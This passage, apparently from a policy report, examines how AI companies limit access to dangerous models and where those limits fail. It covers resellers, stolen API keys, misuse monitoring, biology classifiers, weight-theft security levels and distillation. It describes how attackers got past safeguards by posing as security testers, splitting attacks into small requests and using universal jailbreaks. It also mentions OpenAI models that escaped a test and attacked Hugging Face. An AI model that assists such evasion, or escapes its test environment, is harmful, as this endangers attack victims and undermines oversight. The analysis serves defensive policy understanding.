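OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose data is not retained or who come through another company's platform, where it could see less about who is using the model and why. Knowledge about users is split in the same way between Amazon and Anthropic on Bedrock. An operator that sells through more platforms reaches more defenders, but it has to trust more companies to know who its users are.

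OpenAI kept adding tiers. In August it divided its Daybreak security project into "Blue" and "Red" levels and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, first for a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement. That should help prevent the model from accessing other people's systems by mistake, but it will probably help less if the user lies about which systems are theirs.

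### Fable for everyone, Mythos for some

On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, would join the roughly 50 original Glasswing partners once they met its security requirements. The new organisations included operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Anthropic also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. It could not select that many individually, but it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

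A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests. It also reported that Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. A week is a quick turnaround for something Anthropic had just called a major challenge, though the new safeguards may have been nearly ready.

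Anthropic tried to keep people away from Mythos Preview altogether, but since the split it has let almost anyone use Fable and tries to block certain requests instead. A hospital clerk, a student and a criminal can all ask Fable to summarise a report, and a classifier has to catch any request for help with an attack. A criminal who wants the dangerous abilities therefore no longer has to get onto a list, only to get a request past the safeguards. The next section, on monitoring, covers how often people manage this.

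Anthropic has also opened the vetted tier to applications. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. The security programme also offers advanced cyber abilities on cheaper Claude models, and the price of Mythos has dropped by about two-thirds since the Preview. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore running fairly similar systems, with a guarded model for everyone and a more permissive one for applicants who pass a check.

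Anthropic makes an exception to its 30-day record-keeping rule for some vetted users. Eligible security customers who already had an agreement that no data would be kept can apply it to their use of Mythos 5.2 until customers are able to store the records on their own systems. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers, and some may have legal reasons for wanting no records. But if an outsider got into one of their accounts, investigators would have little evidence to work with.

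### Countries and owners

Operators also exclude whole countries. OpenAI has never officially offered its API in China, but developers there used it anyway, and in June 2024 the company warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Such a block depends on where a connection comes from, so it stops someone connecting directly from Shanghai but not a Shanghai company's office in Singapore, which is a supported country.

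Anthropic admitted in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted countries, including China, were still using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It worried that such firms might have to share data with intelligence services, build applications for the military, or use Claude's answers to train rival models. So in September 2025 it barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. The rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies.

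The Singapore office would now break the rules if a Beijing company owned 60% of it. At 40%, the percentage test alone would not exclude the office, but Anthropic might still decide that the Beijing company controlled it. The ban also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), citing a Financial Times interview, reported that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate is some evidence that Anthropic meant to enforce the rule, since a ban with no effect would not have reduced revenue.

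Anthropic did not explain how it checks ownership. Checking a subsidiary of a listed company may take a few minutes with public records. Checking a private company with a chain of owners in several countries is much harder, and an individual subscriber has no owners to check. The rule can therefore work fairly well against large, well-known companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, but badly against anyone willing to set up a front. The Decoder also noted that people in China could still reach American chatbots despite the official blocks.

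Nationality is separate from location and ownership. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, which became critical in June 2026, when a US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

Shutting people out can also lead to substitutes that make the restriction pointless. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, and this spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Those companies had plenty of other reasons to build models, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of access contributed.

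### Resellers and stolen keys

A person who can't open an account can buy access from someone who has one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models, get round regional limits and don't disclose where their access comes from. The reseller sends its customers' requests through its own account with the AI company, so the company may see one busy customer instead of thousands of people it has never checked.

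The researchers first looked for these services in papers that two major AI conferences had accepted in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated this until they found no new ones. They found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, mostly by authors at institutions in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. The count relies on published code. Companies and criminals rarely publish theirs, so the figures don't show how many of them use such services.

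Resellers get around the regional blocks, but they are unreliable suppliers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

Shadow API services may also sell access to a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (each the address of one model on one service) from three of the services, using a method that identifies a model from its style of answering. Eleven (46%) failed the identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through shadow APIs.

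The 46% figure can't be read as the share of these buyers whom regional blocks keep from the real models, because the identity test is probabilistic, the three services may not be typical, and the models tested included two from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that doesn't shut out Chinese users. But cheating by resellers does make the blocks somewhat more effective, in a way their designers probably didn't plan, because a buyer who wants a restricted model for serious work may pay for it and unknowingly get a worse model.

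This uncertainty extends to safety. Answers from some shadow endpoints scored as almost twice as harmful as the official model's, and answers from others as less harmful. An operator can tune its safeguards carefully and still have no influence over what a reseller passes off under the same name.

Some resellers sell access they haven't paid for. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group, accusing it of using stolen API keys to access the Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and of selling that access with tools to bypass the safeguards. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group had collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed. Those customers had passed whatever checks Microsoft made, but the checks didn't stop other people from using their keys.

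Because Microsoft hosted the models, it could at least cancel the keys, trace the activity and take the people behind it to court.

### How many people can share a restricted model?

Exclusion works best against people who make little effort to get around it. In April 2026, most people who would have used Mythos Preview out of curiosity, or asked it for help with a crude attack, could not get it. Large companies with public owners also have much to lose by breaking an ownership rule. The barriers are weakest against people who already have some access, such as a contractor with a valid login, and against buyers willing to deal with an anonymous reseller. Intelligence agencies can also recruit insiders and steal credentials, but there is no good public evidence of how often they have done so with restricted models.

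The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. With n organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% for the original 50 Glasswing partners and about 87% for 200. If 200,000 organisations had access, as Anthropic's prediction of future demand suggests might happen, each one's yearly chance would have to be about 4,000 times lower, or roughly one in 400,000, to bring the total back to 39%.

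The 1% figure is invented, and real risks aren't independent. For example, a single predictable naming scheme can expose a model to an outsider with any partner's login. Counting partners also leaves out the operator's own suppliers, and the reported route to Mythos ran through a contractor that evaluated models. But Anthropic's security requirements for new partners could lower each one's risk. A large bank with thousands of employees on the system may also be riskier than ten small software projects with two maintainers each.

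A restriction can still keep most people out after a leak. If five people on Discord get into a programme with 200 partners, the operator has kept out almost everyone else, unless the five start selling access. The operator can also end their access by closing the account they used.

An operator has to notice unauthorized users before it can shut them out. The Discord group had reportedly used Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and still had access.

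## Does monitoring of hosted models stop misuse by people who have access?

The Discord group reportedly went unnoticed partly because it asked Mythos for harmless things. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack is easier to notice, because they eventually have to send requests related to it. The operator can look for those requests, block them and close the account. AI companies have published many cases of interrupting misuse this way, but the misuse had often been going on for some time, and some of the users came back or had other models to use.

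### From request to ban

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and add safety classifiers in case the training fails. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer, but one that gives less help to someone trying to make a weapon.

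A single flagged request is weak evidence of misuse, because harmful requests are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier flags 99% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. An operator that banned everyone its classifier flagged could easily ban mostly innocent people.

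Human investigators look into the serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. In some cases they also warn victims, other companies or the authorities. Google also uses classifiers, builds protections into its Gemini models and disables malicious accounts.

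A classifier can act before the user receives any help. An investigation can take days, and the user may keep working in the meantime.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' networks. The hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

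The hackers had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person chose a target, and the system divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a stolen password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People still decided which stolen data to keep, and they had to check Claude's work because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

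Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences, and each small job looked legitimate by itself. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the hackers had stolen data from some victims, and Anthropic saw signs that they had given other teams access to victims' networks. Notifying victims may have done more good than banning accounts, because banning a Claude account doesn't close a back door in a victim's network.

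Monitoring failed to prevent these intrusions, but it did bring them to light, which the developer of an open-weight model could hardly have done.

### What the operator can't see

Anthropic's later cases show that dividing up harmful work still helps users get past safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian user was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces.

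A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Another user was buying goods for Russian defence customers in ways that evaded trade controls. Much of this work consisted of requests for price quotes and supplier details, and thousands of honest purchasing managers send similar requests.

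An operator has a better chance of catching misuse if it compares requests across many conversations and accounts. That requires it to keep records, which some customers have good reasons to refuse. It also means examining the activity of many innocent people more closely.

Sometimes nothing in the conversation reveals the harm. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio's dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people, which talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude's operator couldn't see from any single exchange that the studio had told its customers they were talking to humans.

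People can hide their identity by using stolen API keys. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking political parties, media outlets and think tanks with keys that belonged to other Anthropic customers, which mixed the attack traffic with the customers' own. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks.

### What happens after a ban?

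In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system, and they planned to do the research at a military institute. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't claim that the applicants intended harm.

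The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated anyway. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform sent its traffic through the US and used a service that kept no data. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told the authorities and other AI companies.

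The classifier worked as intended, but the ban did little more than interrupt the platform's operator, who regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. They changed it to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

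A bird flu researcher had a harder time. They exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because of the classifiers on its stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In terms of the earlier formula, the researcher switched to a substitute whose usefulness, e, was low. That is encouraging, though Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards and couldn't see whether the researcher took the harder questions to another company's model.

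A refusal can also fail to stop a project that doesn't need the model much. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI found matching posts across the internet, but hardly anyone had looked at them. The campaign's most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. By the user's account, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which probably hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

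Some groups return to the same company's models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that a probable Russian influence operation had resumed using ChatGPT, this time to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

### Do misusers switch to open-weight models?

Many of them already have open-weight or other local models. The user who asked about Takaichi described a wider harassment programme that ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, on its own computers. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences also ran a model on an internal network.

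In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the use of Claude for further development, but the company acknowledges that the ban had no effect on the system.

In all three cases, people were using local models alongside hosted ones before any ban. The cases therefore show that misusers have a substitute available, but not how many users switch because a company has banned them. The threat reports are a poor source for that number, because an operator usually can't see what users do after they leave.

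The substitutes refuse fewer dangerous requests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's testing placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability. A ban from Claude may therefore be a modest setback for someone with the hardware and skill to run GLM-5.2.

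### How much misuse do companies catch?

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of bans was higher, because the analysis included only cases with enough detail to study. Even the full total wouldn't show how well monitoring works, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts went unnoticed. For example, 832 bans would cover most of the malicious accounts if there were 900 in all, but only about 1% if there were 80,000. A rise in bans is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect better detection or more misuse.

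Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Some of the investigations began outside its own monitoring. For example, it found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who investigate the Wagner mercenary group.

According to the September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards may well have kept attackers away, but there are other possible explanations. Fable had been public for less than three months of the period, weaker models were evidently good enough for many attacks, and Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse.

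OpenAI can also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under invented names. OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact as Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on their country. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create propaganda with it. The ban took away a convenient tool for writing reports, but the operation could probably produce its propaganda without ChatGPT.

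Google can see more than what people type into Gemini because it also owns Mandiant, which helps victims of cyberattacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on Mandiant's investigations for its May 2026 report. Investigators who start with the victim can find attacks that used someone else's model, or that the model's operator missed. The newest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, again covers other companies' tools as well as Gemini. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-backed hackers and criminals are increasingly using systems in which several AI agents work together.

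Outside testers can show whether safeguards are breakable. The non-profit Far.ai tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Because such prompts exist, a low number of detected misuse cases is weak evidence of safety, though the finding doesn't show how often criminals use them.

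### False alarms in biology

An operator can catch more misuse by making its classifiers stricter, but this also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It believed that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The block also caught legitimate questions, such as those from people trying to understand their blood test results, and Opus 5 answered these instead.

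On 7 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulting experts, and retraining it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that fell back to the weaker model by about 85%. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are harmless, or how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and sensitive research questions.

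The change mostly helps patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Better classifiers may never fully solve this problem, because the same question can serve opposite purposes. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone looking for a poison might ask about the same substances.

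Anthropic's own cases also show its classifier allowing potentially dangerous work. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. Two other researchers redesigned toxins with little interference, because Anthropic had built the classifier mainly to stop novices from making known biological weapons.

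Anthropic concluded from these cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would let an operator consider who is asking as well as what they ask. But they also bring back the problems of vetting, such as shared logins and stolen keys.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

A false alarm can matter a great deal in an emergency, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found in July 2026. It was investigating a break-in, later traced to OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, and first tried to analyse the records of the attack with leading closed models through their commercial APIs.

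To analyse the attack, Hugging Face had to send large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code to closed models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", in a disclosure quoted in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 was useful because it didn't refuse to handle attack code, the same behaviour that worried SaferAI.

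Willison, a software developer, thinks that restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect, because attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders who follow the rules run into refusals. His argument is strongest for defenders whom no operator has vetted. OpenAI had been offering verified security teams a model with fewer refusals since April, and an account approved in advance might have spared Hugging Face those refusals. But a company that applies only after discovering a break-in can't wait for approval.

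Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated and that companies shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. He argues that criminals can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Hugging Face also had the staff and equipment to run a large model itself, which a hospital in the middle of an attack probably wouldn't have. Without them, the hospital would have to convince the operator of a hosted model that it was the victim.

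## Can a company keep its model from being stolen or copied?

Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own hardware because Z.AI had published the weights. Somebody who stole the weights of a closed model could run it in the same way, and the developer would have no account to close and no records to search. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. A company can try to prevent theft with better computer security, but copying is harder to prevent because the company sells the answers that the copier needs.

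### Two early leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and Meta could no longer control who had the model. In January 2024, a compressed model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, counts one known leak of a leading model, "and arguably two".

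Apparently nobody had to break into the developer's servers in either case, because outsiders already had copies. Vetting researchers gave Meta little protection once one of them, or someone close to them, decided to share the file. The leak probably made little lasting difference, because Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023. A leak would matter much more if the developer considered the model too dangerous to publish.

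### Five kinds of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, bribe an employee, tamper with a supplier's equipment or plug in a malicious USB cable, which costs about $180. Attackers had already used most of these methods, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

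The researchers then divided attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) to match each one.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor logins and a record of who accesses sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
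| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers | Limits on outgoing data that are built into the hardware |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

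A company has to protect every route to its weights, because one weak route is enough for a thief. It might encrypt the weights and guard its data centre, but lose the model because a researcher left a spare copy on a poorly protected machine. RAND therefore puts some fairly mundane steps near the top of its list, such as keeping weights in fewer places and letting fewer people use them.

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

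AI has probably made this ranking of attackers out of date. RAND treated a large supply of zero-day flaws as something that mainly states have. A criminal group might attack more like an intelligence agency if it had a model as good at finding these flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders can use such models too, but a company has to find and fix the flaws in all its systems, because a thief needs only one working route to the weights.

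### What level do AI companies meet?

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released its model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard should protect the weights against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

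This is close to RAND's SL3, but it leaves out some of the people best placed to steal a model. Anthropic did add a control on them, requiring an employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Two employees working together could presumably still get around this control.

Less is known about other companies. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by Far.ai, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies don't state this publicly. If the estimate is right, most of them could probably stop a lone professional hacker, but not a determined intelligence agency. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes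 and trying to turn SL5, the top level, into a standard that companies could adopt.

A lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that no model had been stolen. Most state-backed hacking groups go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that stole a model would also have good reason to use it in secret.

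### Slowing a thief down

The sheer size of a leading model's weights helps the defender, because a thief has to move the whole file. In 2025 Anthropic introduced "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how quickly data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. If a thief starts copying them, the transfer should take long enough for the security team to notice and block it.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could send it out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, or in about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

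Compression shortens these times. If the thief first reduces each parameter to half a byte, the slower transfer takes about 46 days. The copy may perform a little worse, but a thief might accept that to get a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Serving customers also weakens the limit, because their answers have to leave the building. Suppose a data centre sends customers a million tokens (word fragments) every second, at four bytes each. The company can't set its limit below the 32 megabits a second this requires without slowing its own service. A thief who used all of this capacity would have the uncompressed file in about three days, but somebody would notice that customers had stopped getting answers. Disguising the weights as ordinary traffic and using only 1% of the capacity would take more than nine months. If the same model ran in ten such data centres, and the thief took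 a tenth of the file from each, that would fall to about a month.

So the limit is useful even for a busy service, as long as someone watches for small, persistent leaks. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Both could be right about different systems, since a server that only sends text to customers needs little outgoing capacity, but researchers who move large files between sites every day need a lot.

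Anthropic called its controls "preliminary" and said only that it expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. The controls also don't stop a thief from carrying the weights out of the building on a thumb-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte. RAND's higher security levels therefore ban personal devices near the machines and require searches.

Every company that hosts the model also has to apply similar protections. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to do this, but on Bedrock, for example, it has to trust Amazon to comply.

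### Why an air gap can't protect a public service

Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. This would make sense for a model the company is storing or studying. A hacker in another country can't download a file from a network with no outside connection, and would have to recruit an employee or get a device into the room.

A public service can't work this way, because the computers that hold the weights must have some connection to customers. For this reason, RAND's SL5 makes an exception for weights in production use. A company could isolate its master copy and still have the model stolen from one of the thousands of machines that serve customers.

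RAND recommends developing special hardware for these machines. Banks already use sealed devices that can sign a transaction with a secret key but have no function for revealing the key. A similar device for AI would accept and return text but have no command for reading out the weights. Confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine while a chip works on it, is a step in this direction. Nearly all of RAND's experts supported it, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024.

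But even a perfect device of this kind would have to let the answers out, and a rival can learn from those.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It collects 100,000 faulty programs, sends them to a stronger model through an API and saves the answers. It runs the corrected programs and throws away the ones that don't work. Then it trains the student to predict each remaining answer, one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

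Loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the faulty program, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token after seeing everything before it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10% adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one to which it gave 90% adds about 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, including for programs it has never seen.

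"Distillation" originally referred only to training a student model on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the one token it picks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs don't reveal enough for this. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies do now.

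A rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts or to generate thousands of new exercises. It may especially want the reasoning a model produces before answering, which many companies hide for this reason.

AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in training that year's leading models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

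Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. The distiller still has to build and train its own model, and it learns little about abilities its queries don't cover. It also needs continued access to learn from the original model's next version, and the operator can try to cut that off.

### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

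That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts. Variations of one prompt about a narrow skill would arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and some accounts shared payment methods or sent requests in synchronised bursts. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

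Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, but some of its requests were more inventive. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training material that Claude would not normally have revealed.

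Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers. The later figures in this table come from its September report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
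| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

Better detection may explain some of the increase. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). The September figure is five times higher, and the periods covered by the two figures overlap by up to two months. Either Alibaba's use grew sharply in the summer, or Anthropic had missed much of it before.

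Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to the companies with high confidence, partly because it used technical details of the requests to match them to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and trace them to specific DeepSeek researchers. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check them. But according to Just Security, OpenAI gave a similar account to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had disguised where their requests came from.

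The Chinese government has denied wrongdoing. Its embassy in Washington said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar, and its Ministry of Commerce later called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". But Chinese sources suggest that distilling American models is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

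### The US government's response

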